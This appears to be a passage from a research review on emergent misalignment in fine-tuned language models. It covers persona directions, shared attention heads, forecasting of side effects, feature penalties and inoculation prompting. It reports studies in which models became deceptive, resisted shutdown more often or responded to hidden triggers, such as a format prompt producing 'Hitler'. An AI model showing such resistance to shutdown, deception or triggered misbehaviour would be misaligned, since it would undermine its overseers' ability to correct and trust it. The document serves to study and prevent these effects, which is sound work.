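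Removing the subspace only after training, while the misaligned model wrote its answers, eliminated about 36 per cent of the misalignment (95 per cent interval 17 to 52). This counts against the simplest shared-mechanism explanation, which predicts that most of the broad change would disappear. However, removing a subspace is cruder than restoring it to its original state, because removal also deletes information the original model used.

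The gradient and activation results can both hold, because a subspace of activations is not a set of weights. A layer that can't write along the persona directions can still change the input to later layers, and those layers can write along those directions using their existing weights. Nadaf also subtracted the persona component from the finished weight update. The component made up only 0.3 per cent of the update, and removing it left the misalignment in place. A mechanism can therefore be compact in activations while the weight change that alters it is spread out. The gradient experiment trained fewer kinds of matrix than the activation experiment, so the two results are not exactly comparable.

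All of these results come from one model, trained with LoRA. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Nadaf, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) also reduced misalignment in models of two other sizes by removing a persona direction during training. But steering a 7-billion-weight model away from this direction during training increased misalignment from 24 to 51 per cent. Their explanation is that subtraction can push the persona value below zero, which training then compensates for. So even if a persona is the shared mechanism, pushing against it during training can increase misalignment.

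### The search for a shared circuit

A direction in the residual stream shows what a model represents but not which components produce it. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for these components in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, one fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports recommendations. For each model, they estimated a misalignment direction from 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the activations along that direction.

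Three heads appeared in the top five for all three models. If each top five were chosen at random from the 368 candidates, the expected number of heads common to all three would be about 0.001. Random choice is too weak a baseline, though, because some heads probably have larger effects in any fine-tuned version of the same model. Haseeb and Tahir provided a better test when they replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model.

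| Training data | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

A few heads therefore accounted for about three quarters of the misalignment in two models and about two fifths in the third. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between models. When the researchers moved these heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model to another, the outputs recovered 59 to 119 per cent of the original heads' effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers.

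This is the best evidence so far for a common set of components, but it comes from nine prompts and one training run per dataset. All the answer pairs used to find the heads came from the medical model, which may have made the three models look more alike. A head's output also includes changes passed on from earlier layers, so these heads may carry the misalignment without being where training created it. They could also be a common path for many overlapping features. All three datasets consist of dangerous advice, so the experiment doesn't show that insecure code would use the same heads.

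### Misalignment that depends on the data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that misalignment spreads according to similarity with the training data rather than through a general evil persona. They measured how far 822 prompts were from the centre of the training data in the original model's activations, then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers for harmfulness. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, closer prompts tended to produce more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 in the original models.

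The overlap explanation predicts a gradual decline with distance, but the same pattern could arise if the model learned to adopt a harmful persona mainly in situations like the training examples. The correlation was also calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where it was strongest, so it would probably be weaker for individual prompts. For the three advice datasets, nearby prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer, though this was not a clear problem for insecure code.

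Li and colleagues also told the original models to be evil, or gave them eight examples of evil answers. Neither method produced a consistent decline with distance. The correlations for the evil instruction ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. So fine-tuning differs from telling a model to play a villain on every prompt, but it could still strengthen a persona feature more on some prompts than on others.

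Their comparison of datasets is harder to reconcile with one universal mechanism. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the misalignment directions for medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 4.48 to 1.30 per cent, while removing the insecure-code direction increased it to 15.28 per cent. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5 per cent, even though the content stayed the same.

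These directions come from averages over whole answers, so they may include differences in format or content as well as misalignment. Those differences could make two related mechanisms look unrelated, but they would not easily explain why removing one direction made the medical model worse. The convergence that Nadaf and Haseeb and Tahir found may hold for similar datasets but not for all harmful data.

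### Interference and lost abilities

Minegishi and colleagues, whom Vetter and colleagues cite, found more direct support for the overlap explanation. Fine-tuning data were more likely to cause emergent misalignment when the data's features lay close to toxic features. This is the close-neighbour effect derived above. But a persona feature could be one of those neighbours. Overlap would then explain how training on code reaches the persona, and the persona would explain why the effects spread to other subjects.

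Interference can also damage abilities, and *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes how this could happen. In varied text, any two features rarely occur together. If each is independently active 1 per cent of the time, both are active together only 0.01 per cent of the time, so an overlap between them seldom matters. Shi and colleagues describe the extreme case, where a single dimension stores two features. As the features become rarer, a readout that sets negative values to zero can recover both almost perfectly, whereas any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

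Narrow data make certain features occur together again and again. Chen and colleagues argue that, when space is short, the model does better on such data by merging the features. Suppose that two perpendicular features, f₁ and f₂, merge into their average direction,

u = (f₁ + f₂)/√2.

If a later input contains only f₁, at strength 1, the model represents it as

(u · f₁)u = ½f₁ + ½f₂.

Half of the original signal is gone, and a false signal for f₂ appears. If another word depends on f₂, the model may now output that word by mistake. This can happen without a change to any single shared mechanism, and different narrow datasets would merge different features.

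The proposed remedy, a training loss called AEGIS, limits how far fine-tuning moves activations towards competing words. Across three model families and 14 training tasks, it outperformed representative existing methods on both the target tasks and general abilities. This supports the idea that such movements cause damage, but not necessarily that merged features cause the movements, because limiting unwanted output changes could help whatever causes them.

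Lost abilities and emergent misalignment may well have different causes. In tests by Domingues and colleagues, several models became much more deceptive with little change in their abilities. If misalignment came from indiscriminate interference, we would expect more damage to those abilities. A change in persona would affect what the model tends to say but leave most of its knowledge intact.

### Which experiments separate the explanations

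Steering results fit both explanations, because adding a feature to the activations also strengthens its neighbours, by the same formula that describes interference. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced broad misalignment with a single rank-one LoRA adapter. This result also fits both explanations, because the one direction that the adapter adds to a layer's output may represent a persona or overlap with many features that later layers use separately.

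Dividing harmful data among several subjects should distinguish the explanations better. Nadaf kept the total at about 230,000 tokens and compared training on a harmful mix of four subjects with two alternatives: combining the weight updates from four separate training runs, and training on an equally varied mix of harmless data. The harmful mix raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 more than the combined updates and 13.0 more than the harmless mix. This supports a shared mechanism, but the result depends on the measure. When Nadaf also took the probability of aligned answers into account, the harmful mix scored 9.2 lower than the combined updates, though still 6.3 higher than the harmless mix. Judged answers were misaligned 26.9 per cent of the time after training on the harmful mix and 15.4 per cent on average after training on a single subject, but this difference was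 not statistically significant.

The speaker explanation also predicts that insecure code causes more misalignment than the same code written for teaching, but this prediction failed in the same model. In Nadaf's runs, misalignment rates were 1.8 to 5.2 per cent for insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for the teaching version. Misalignment was weak in all of these runs, so they don't overturn the clearer contrast in GPT-4o, but they show that it isn't universal.

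The evidence fits a few shared mechanisms better than either a single persona or general disruption. The repair with health advice suggests that broad misbehaviour can disappear while part of the narrow habit remains. Replacing attention heads suggests that a few components can account for much of the broad misbehaviour. But the insecure-code and medical directions in Olmo-3.1-32B were too different for one direction to explain both. Emergent misalignment is therefore compatible with a sparse shift in mechanisms, although the subject of the training data is a poor predictor of which mechanisms will shift.

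A more decisive experiment would exchange activations between the original and fine-tuned models while both read the same text. Researchers would first restore only the persona subspace in the fine-tuned model to its original values. They would then keep the fine-tuned values in that subspace and restore everything else in the same layer. If a shared persona causes the broad misalignment, the first exchange should remove most of it but leave the trained behaviour, and the second should leave most of the misalignment. If many overlaps outside the subspace cause it, the results should be reversed. The experiment would also need a control subspace that carries as much of the model's activity as the persona subspace, and training data in more than one format.

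## Forecasting side effects before training

A broad side effect does less harm if a developer can predict it. In principle, the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis makes this easy, because a developer could find the mechanism that the data will change and list the behaviours that depend on it. But nobody has a full list of a large model's mechanisms, so most researchers have tried to forecast side effects without one.

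### A benchmark for forecasts

In *Alignment Forecasting* (September 2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues built a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions. Each asks how likely it is that fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would make a failure mode, such as deception or sycophancy, meaningfully more common. The benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes. Ten of the datasets have a narrow flaw, such as a tutor padding essays to satisfy a grading rubric. Six contain accurate answers on subjects like astronomy. The other 16 contain ordinary training conversations, most with flawed examples mixed in.

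To find the right answers, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models and tested them before and after. The test for each failure mode has 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer out of four, and every model answered each question 20 times. A failure mode counts as having emerged if the rise in misaligned answers is statistically significant and also exceeds a floor,

τ = μ + Kσ,

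where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the change when the same model trains on the six harmless datasets. They chose K for each model so that harmless training would cross the floor at most 5 per cent of the time. Suppose that μ and σ are both 0.5 percentage points and K is 2, which puts the floor at 1.5 points. A rise from 3 to 4 per cent might be statistically significant, but it would not count, because harmless data could easily have caused it.

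The final test used 426 questions about the five most capable models and nine datasets, none of which was used to fit the forecasters. The failure mode emerged in 22 per cent of these cases. The main score is AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case where the failure emerged than to a randomly chosen case where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
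|---|---|
| The model about to undergo training | 0.448 |
| Frontier models, prompted directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned to forecast | 0.682 |
| Frontier models that also see results from weaker models | 0.72–0.76 |
| A frontier model given four signals | 0.785 |
| The same four signals in a logistic regression | 0.801 |

AUROC measures only how well a forecaster ranks cases, so a forecaster can score well even when its probabilities are badly off. The Brier score measures how accurate the probabilities are. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The logistic regression scored 0.134. The frontier model, given the same signals, scored 0.206, which is worse than the 0.173 from forecasting 22 per cent every time.

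### The four signals

The forecaster uses these signals:

- the base rate, or how often the failure mode emerged in earlier training runs on other models and datasets
- coherence, or how deliberately and consistently the dataset pushes a model towards that failure mode
- breadth, which is the dataset's highest coherence score for any failure mode
- the prior rate, or how often the model already chose the misaligned answers before training.

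The coherence scores come from two AI models. One samples 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a short report, and the other scores the report and some raw examples against each failure mode. With every signal measured in standard deviations from its average, the fitted equation is

log-odds = −1.97 + 0.96 (base rate) + 2.40 (breadth) − 0.50 (coherence) − 0.19 (prior rate).

Breadth has by far the largest weight because failure modes tend to emerge together. Across datasets, breadth had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failure modes that emerged. A dataset that strongly encourages one kind of misbehaviour is therefore more likely to produce others too. This would be expected if training shifts something the failure modes share, such as the persona subspace, although the forecaster does not test for such a shift.

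The weight exaggerates the importance of breadth. Breadth and coherence have a correlation of 0.97, so they nearly always rise together. A rise of one standard deviation in both multiplies the odds by about 6.7, compared with 11 when only breadth rises. When Chen and colleagues removed breadth and refitted the equation, AUROC went from 0.797 to 0.809, so coherence can replace breadth. Removing both breadth and coherence lowered AUROC to 0.736, and removing the base rate lowered it to 0.655.

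The forecaster also uses very little information about the model. Three of its signals are the same for every model, so only the prior rate can distinguish two models trained on the same data, and its weight is small. Yet Domingues and colleagues found that Ministral-3-14B changed a great deal when trained on datasets that barely changed Qwen3.8-27B. The forecaster is better at identifying dangerous datasets than at predicting which models they will affect.

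### What the multiple-choice test misses

Picking a bad answer from a list is different from writing one. Also, excluding the harmless datasets, 15 per cent of the cases that counted as emerged had a rise of less than one percentage point. Dropping or relabelling such cases made little difference to the forecaster's score, so they don't explain its success, but they do show that a side effect can count as "emerged" when it is too small to matter much in practice.

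Chen and colleagues had mixed results using the forecasts to clean data. They took 1,000 ordinary conversations, removed the 244 that an AI classifier flagged with the help of the forecasts, and trained GPT-4.1 on the rest. This slightly reduced misaligned answers on the multiple-choice questions, but removing 244 conversations at random reduced them more. In longer, open-ended conversations with an AI auditor, the model trained on the filtered data was not clearly better than one trained on everything. The forecasts may still be accurate for whole datasets, since the forecaster was never fitted to evaluate single examples. All the evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, so reinforcement learning and larger datasets are untested.

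### Running the data through the model

Forecasts that use the model's internals could, in theory, supply the missing information about the model. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to do this with little compute. The method runs the model on the fine-tuning examples before any fine-tuning and averages its last-token activations at each layer. It then adds these averages, scaled by a strength α, to the model's activations while the model answers test questions. If fine-tuning acts roughly like adding a constant vector to the activations, the altered answers should resemble those of the fine-tuned model. The traces that Minder and colleagues found on unrelated text make this assumption plausible for narrow data.

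One test used datasets designed to give Qwen3-14B a preference for something the examples never seem to mention. The table shows how often the model named each favourite.

| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

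The first two forecasts are good. The third is in the right direction but misses most of the change, and the fourth is in the wrong direction. Fine-tuning on a normal dataset also cut the preference for New York, to 0.8 per cent, so the fall probably had little to do with the hidden bias.

These forecasts also benefited from hindsight, because Wang and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. A developer who doesn't know the outcome would need another way to choose the strength, and one that is slightly too high makes the model write nonsense. With features from four Reagan examples, the forecast was 17.6 per cent at a strength of 2 and zero at a strength of 3. The method's main advantage is that it takes about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning.

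### The first gradient step

The formula for a single gradient step suggests another forecast: calculate the first step and see which way it pushes the answers to unrelated questions. Nadaf tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. For each test prompt, a margin M records how much more probable a misaligned answer is than an aligned one. The forecast is

R = ∇M · u, with u = −sign(∇L),

where L is the loss on the fine-tuning data. The sign appears because Adam's rescaling has only one gradient to go by at the first step, so every weight moves by the same amount, up or down.

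Nadaf then trained the model and measured the margins at six checkpoints. Across 75 groups of prompts, the correlation between the forecast and the actual movement was 0.77 to 0.80. The relationship was about the same at step 20 as at step 375. One might expect a formula for one small step to do worse, since Lee and colleagues found that influence can change sign during training.

However, most of the method's success comes from knowing which prompts are easy to move. Across prompts, the forecasts for insecure code and for the same code written for teaching correlated at 0.99, and their average sizes differed by only about 7 per cent. The method also ranks datasets badly. On a scale-free version of the forecast, ordinary chat data scored 0.0233 and insecure code 0.0192, so a developer using the score to choose the safer dataset would have picked the insecure code. The firm with the legal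 letters could use the first gradient step to decide which questions to retest after training, but not whether its letters are safe.

### Activations before fine-tuning

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also predicts which questions a model will answer harmfully after narrow fine-tuning. The researchers used the model's activations on each test question before fine-tuning to fit a regression that predicts how harmless its answer will be afterwards. On held-out questions, the regression explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores. But fitting it requires scores from a model that has already been fine-tuned, so it could save a developer some testing but not the training run.

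The same researchers linked the overlap between training prompts and test questions to similar shifts in activations, and measuring this overlap requires no such scores. In a middle layer of two Qwen models with 32 billion weights, it explained 84 per cent of the variation in how similar those shifts were, while overlap with random directions explained about 3 per cent. In the last layer, though, overlap with the training prompts explained only 26 per cent. The measure also forecasts shifts in activations, an intermediate step before any change in behaviour.

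### Side effects of steering

Steering doesn't change any weights, which makes it easier to study how pushing a model towards one behaviour affects others. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered each of three models, with 4 to 12 billion weights, towards about 50 behaviours, such as conciseness or taking the initiative. An AI judge then scored the results for 67 behaviours on a four-point scale. Between 33 and 50 per cent of the possible side effects were statistically significant, with a typical size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering in random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points.

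The side effects were widespread but structured. One pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64 per cent of the variance. The thousands of measured effects varied as if they had only about five independent dimensions, compared with 23 to 26 after shuffling. A few shared patterns can therefore produce many side effects, as a few shared mechanisms might after fine-tuning.

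Many developers check for side effects by measuring the cosine between two steering directions. The cosine explained at most 19 per cent of the variation in side effects on behaviours left out of the fitting, and its best variant explained 23 per cent. Because the cosine is the same whichever behaviour is steered, it can't capture the difference between A's effect on B and B's effect on A, which are often not the same. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent of cases.

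The interference formula for overlapping features has the same symmetry, because it assumes that later layers read a feature along the direction that represents it. Ong and colleagues drop this assumption. Their forecast for the effect of behaviour i on behaviour j is

(Wvᵢ) · rⱼ,

where vᵢ is the steering direction, W is a linear estimate of how the layers in between transform it, and rⱼ is the direction along which a probe detects behaviour j. They fitted W and the probes on up to about 2,000 ordinary responses per model, without steering anything. Among the tenth of side effects with the strongest forecasts, the method got the direction right in 68 to 78 per cent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common direction.

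The method was less good at predicting the size of side effects. A behaviour's average sensitivity to other kinds of steering better predicted which effects would be largest, but measuring that takes many steering experiments. The rank correlation between forecast and measured side effects was only 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.79 or above between two halves of the measurements, so the method misses a lot of predictable structure. CLaRE was much better at ranking the ripple effects of single edits, but its task was easier because it predicted only their size.

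### Datasets built to surprise

The flawed datasets in the forecasting benchmark mostly contain examples of the misbehaviour they cause. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for harder cases to forecast, in which a dataset reads like ordinary training data but causes behaviour that a reader would not expect. In one of their search methods, an evolutionary one, an AI model repeatedly revises a description of a dataset and keeps the versions that score best. They tested candidate datasets of about 150 examples by fine-tuning a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights on them.

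The search produced 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown and behaving as if it were the 19th century. One consists of everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. Such effects also occur by accident. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset on business skills that made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, an effect discovered after the model's release.

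Machine learning researchers read some of the datasets and predicted which of the eight behaviours each would cause. They picked a behaviour that the dataset did cause in 63 per cent of trials, and a frontier model did so in 86 per cent. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, because the datasets caused about half of the behaviours on average. But always answering "resisting shutdown" would have scored about 67 per cent, better than the researchers, because two thirds of the datasets made the fine-tuned model resist shutdown more often. The frontier model's 86 per cent is also less impressive than it looks, because it picked the behaviour that the search had aimed for in only 57 per cent of trials, and most of its other correct answers were "resisting shutdown".

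These results show that reading the data has limits, even for a strong model. They don't show how common surprising datasets are, because the search selected for surprise. Most of the effects were not specific to the small Qwen model, since 72 per cent of the datasets also caused their target behaviour in all five of the other models tested. That share was 84 per cent for datasets whose effect all the AI auditors predicted and 53 per cent for those whose effect none of them predicted. The effects that are hardest to see in the data may therefore depend more on the model, and the four-signal forecaster is weakest on effects of that kind. Some effects also failed to reappear when Ye and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning, and nobody can predict from the data alone which runs will fail to produce the effect.

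### Whether any forecast relies on modularity

The methods need very different amounts of access to the model, but only one depends on finding the parts that perform a particular function.

| Forecast | Access to the model | Other information | Needs located parts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four signals (Chen and colleagues) | Its answers to test questions | Results of earlier training runs | No |
| Average activations of the data (Wang and colleagues) | Activations in every layer | A suitable strength | No |
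| First gradient step (Nadaf) | Weights and gradients | Examples of good and bad answers | No |
| Activations for test questions (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*) | Activations in one layer | Some scores after fine-tuning | No |
| Steering (Ong and colleagues) | Activations in two layers | Ratings of ordinary responses | No |
| Shared components (Li and colleagues) | Effects of individual connections | Models already fine-tuned on each task | Yes |

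Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) describe the last method in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned four models with up to 7 billion weights on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. For each task, they used gradients to estimate the effect of every connection, then listed the components joined by the 400 most important connections. Fine-tuning on one task usually made a model worse at a different kind of task, and the loss tended to be greater when the two tasks shared more components. When they froze the shared components during fine-tuning, the model kept some of the ability it would otherwise have lost, which suggests that the overlap was a cause of the damage.

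Li and colleagues identified the components in models that they had already fine-tuned, so this isn't yet a forecast made before training. The method requires only that researchers can find the components that matter for each task, not that the model be modular, with separate components for separate tasks. Its predictions are based on where those components overlap. If each task had a fully separate set of components, the overlap would be zero and the method would predict no such damage.

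## Keeping an update local in an ordinary network

A developer who expects side effects can try to prevent them during training. For an existing model, the main options are to restrict which weights can change, penalize changes in chosen features, adjust what the training data imply, or compress the update into a smaller part of the network.

### Training only a located circuit

Locate-then-update training is the most direct application of the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. Researchers find the circuit for a task and fine-tune only that circuit, freezing the rest of the model. If the task requires changes to only a few mechanisms, the model should learn it as well as it would with full fine-tuning, with fewer side effects.

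Chen and colleagues, who found that circuits migrate during ordinary fine-tuning, tested this on Mistral-7B. They trained the model on a target task together with science questions, which represented the abilities it should keep. In one version, they trained every weight. In another, they trained only the 800 components that mattered most for the target task before training. As a control, they trained 800 randomly chosen components with the same balance of attention and MLPs.

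On arithmetic, training only the located components gave higher accuracy than training everything, but training random components worked about as well. The benefit therefore seems to come from changing fewer components, regardless of which ones. Chen and colleagues think the original circuit omits components that training would otherwise have brought into use, so freezing them hinders training. Their finding that training a larger circuit beat training randomly chosen components supports this. Training also went better with the circuit from a model that had already been fine-tuned, but finding that circuit requires completing an unrestricted run first.

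Earlier studies had reported large benefits from locating components before updating them. Chen and colleagues call this an "illusion of effectiveness" and attribute it to the choice of tasks, because those studies mostly edited or removed knowledge, which depends on MLPs, whose circuits move less. To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues trained models to forget either biology facts or how to continue a repeated pattern. In the table, "forgotten" is the error rate on the material the model should forget.

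| To forget | Components trained | Forgotten | Accuracy on science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology facts | All | 68.5% | 46.7% |
| Biology facts | Random | 71.6% | 44.1% |
| Biology facts | Located | 73.6% | 45.7% |
| Pattern copying | All | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| Pattern copying | Random | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Pattern copying | Located | 95.5% | 36.7% |

Locating the components helped more with facts than with the skill, as predicted. But even for facts, the located components beat random ones by only about 2 points, and two tasks are too few to establish a rule. The word "illusion" also seems a little strong, since locating components did help with the kind of task those studies examined.

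Researchers can also use circuits to decide where to place adapters. Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *MechSparse*, used activation patching to score every attention head and MLP in an 8-billion-weight model, then trained LoRA adapters only at the highest-scoring sites. The main task was to find names in Swahili text and return them in a strict format. The study compared patching with less compute-intensive ways of choosing sites under the same budget. The task score accounts for both missed names and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

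| Basis for choosing sites | Score | Time to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Size of activations | 0.539 | 19 seconds |
| Activation patching | 0.511 | About 100 minutes |
| Size of weights | 0.496 | 11 seconds |
| Random choice | 0.433 | None |
| Gradients | 0.338 | A short training pass |

Patching clearly beat random choice here, but it did worse than a measure that takes 19 seconds to compute. A translation task showed no reliable difference between the methods. Ha Xuan and colleagues suggest that components with large activations handle the rigid output format, while patching finds components that respond to the content. That may be right, but patching's lead on finding the names themselves (0.208 against 0.202) was smaller than the variation between training runs.

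The experiment measured only how well the models learned the task, so even if patching had done better, we wouldn't know whether it produced fewer side effects.

### Penalizing features linked to misalignment

A developer can also leave the weights free to change and penalize a particular change in the activations. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, did this to prevent emergent misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first fine-tuned a copy on bad financial advice and used a sparse autoencoder to see which features changed in layer 20. From these they selected 20 features that could cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned copy. Then they started again from the original model with the loss

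L = L_task + λ L_block,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and L_block is the average, over the tokens of the training responses, of

Σ_{k∈K⁺} max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)² + Σ_{k∈K⁻} max(0, zₖ⁰ − zₖ)².

Here zₖ is the strength of feature k in the model during training, and zₖ⁰ is its strength in a frozen copy of the original model given the same text. K⁺ contains the features that grow stronger with misalignment, and K⁻ contains those that grow weaker.

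The penalty applies only when a feature in K⁺ rises above its strength in the original model. If that strength was 2, raising it to 3 adds 1 to the sum and raising it to 4 adds 4. The penalty therefore never pushes the feature below its original value. This may avoid the problem Nadaf, Drake and Eberstadt encountered, where steering a model away from a persona direction made it more misaligned.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu set a demanding test in which the model had to learn to give bad financial advice but still behave well on everything else. Without the penalty, 40 per cent of its answers to unrelated prompts were misaligned. Setting λ to 1,000 reduced this to 21 per cent with almost no drawbacks. Setting λ to 100,000 reduced it to 2.8 per cent, but 12 per cent of the answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 gave a better trade-off, reducing misalignment from 38 to 3 per cent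 while incoherence stayed near its usual level.

Penalizing the same 20 features worked for six other kinds of flawed data, including bad legal advice and vulnerable code. At one setting, misalignment fell by an average of 93 per cent, incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the model showed the trained behaviour about 4 per cent less often. Penalizing random features, or those that had changed most, worked less well or not at all.

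This result strengthens the case that a few shared mechanisms underlie emergent misalignment. The model learned the narrow habit with little of the broad misalignment, unlike Nadaf's model with its persona subspace removed.

### How misalignment returns around the penalty

The protection weakened when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer. Misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. A simplified calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose that strengthening a penalized feature by x lowers the task loss by ax. The total loss then changes by

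−ax + λx²,

which is lowest at x = a/(2λ). A large λ keeps this feature close to its original strength. But if some other feature also lowers the task loss, even slightly, and isn't on the list, training can strengthen it without any penalty. Over enough steps, small gains of this kind can add up.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations for the return:

- **The features changed their meaning.** The autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well after long training, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.
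- **Later layers worked around the penalty.** Misalignment still returned when the researchers froze all the layers after layer 20, so changes in those layers were not necessary.
- **Other features in layer 20 took over.** A new search found more features in that layer that could control misalignment. Adding them to the penalty kept misalignment consistently lower in another long run.

The third explanation fits best. In another test, the researchers replaced the misaligned model's layer 20 activations with the original model's as it wrote its answers. This eliminated the misalignment, so the signal must pass through that layer. But replacing a whole layer doesn't show how many features carry the signal. A developer could keep adding features to the list, but nobody knows how many it would need.

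The method also takes a fair amount of work to set up. It requires a sparse autoencoder, a deliberately misaligned model to find the features, and a second copy of the original model running throughout training. Published feature lists remove some of this work for the models they cover.

### Explaining the unwanted trait away

Inoculation prompting changes the training data instead of the loss. The developer trains the model on examples with an added instruction to show the unwanted trait, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were both in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, but often still in capitals.

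The same approach works on emergent misalignment. Training on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" produced far less misalignment on unrelated questions, although the model still wrote insecure code without the instruction. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training responses less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. This agrees with the formula for a single gradient step, with the instruction playing the same part as the teacher's request in the example of the two kinds of author. An instruction that mentioned coding but not flaws did not reduce the misalignment.

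Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on code written to cheat its tests, misleading patterns in restaurant reviews, flattery and toxic replies. Instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually gave better protection, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth case, none of the instructions drew out any cheating before training, but they still reduced it afterwards. They may have made cheating more likely but still too rare to appear in the samples.

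Small changes in wording can matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery much more than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". The developer also has to know the unwanted trait in advance. Early experiments in two settings suggested that longer training weakens the protection, as it does with *BLOCK-EM*. Two of the six models Wichers and colleagues tested also became more willing to misbehave when asked.

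Safety training can also interfere with the instruction. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which replaces the instruction with an adapter, the usual instructions often failed to make the model give bad advice before training, perhaps because it refused harmful requests. Telling it to play a villainous advisor worked better.

### Triggers that remain after inoculation

A model can learn the unwanted trait and show it only in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found this in GPT-4.1 after inoculated training on insecure code. The model behaved well on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These prompts did not cause misaligned answers in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

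In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography and were written in a distinctive format. When a prompt used that format and asked for the model's name, it answered "Hitler" 31 per cent of the time. They also trained ten models with an inoculation prompt, an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Seven of these models answered "Hitler" at most 1 per cent of the time. But the rate rose to nearly 100 per cent when the inoculation prompt was used again, and it was also substantial when the models were instructed never to adopt unexpected characters. After training with a different inoculation prompt, far fewer prompts triggered the answer, so the outcome depends heavily on the wording.

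These results also weaken two earlier reasons for thinking that narrow training would stay narrow. One was that a control model trained on insecure code for teaching seemed not to become broadly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues repeated that training with GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when the question included classroom wording like that in the training data. The rate for GPT-4o was 0.3 per cent.

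GPT-4o trained on ordinary data mixed with 20 per cent insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but the rate was 22.3 per cent when the prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings. Training on good conversations after the insecure code worked better, and 10,000 of them brought the rate under the Python-string prompt down to 0.41 per cent.

Training on the model's own responses also helps. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained it on them. The zero-gradient result ruled out using unfiltered samples, so they discarded every response containing a word that began with "a". Under the inoculation prompt, 11.6 per cent of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6 per cent after training on another model's responses. Harmless and opposite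 versions of the prompt no longer triggered any misalignment. In a similar experiment, the method helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

Marking contexts with an invented word did not keep the update local. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) taught models a new token to mark the contexts in which misbehaviour was expected. Every test prompt containing the token increased misalignment, and negated prompts or English synonyms often did too.

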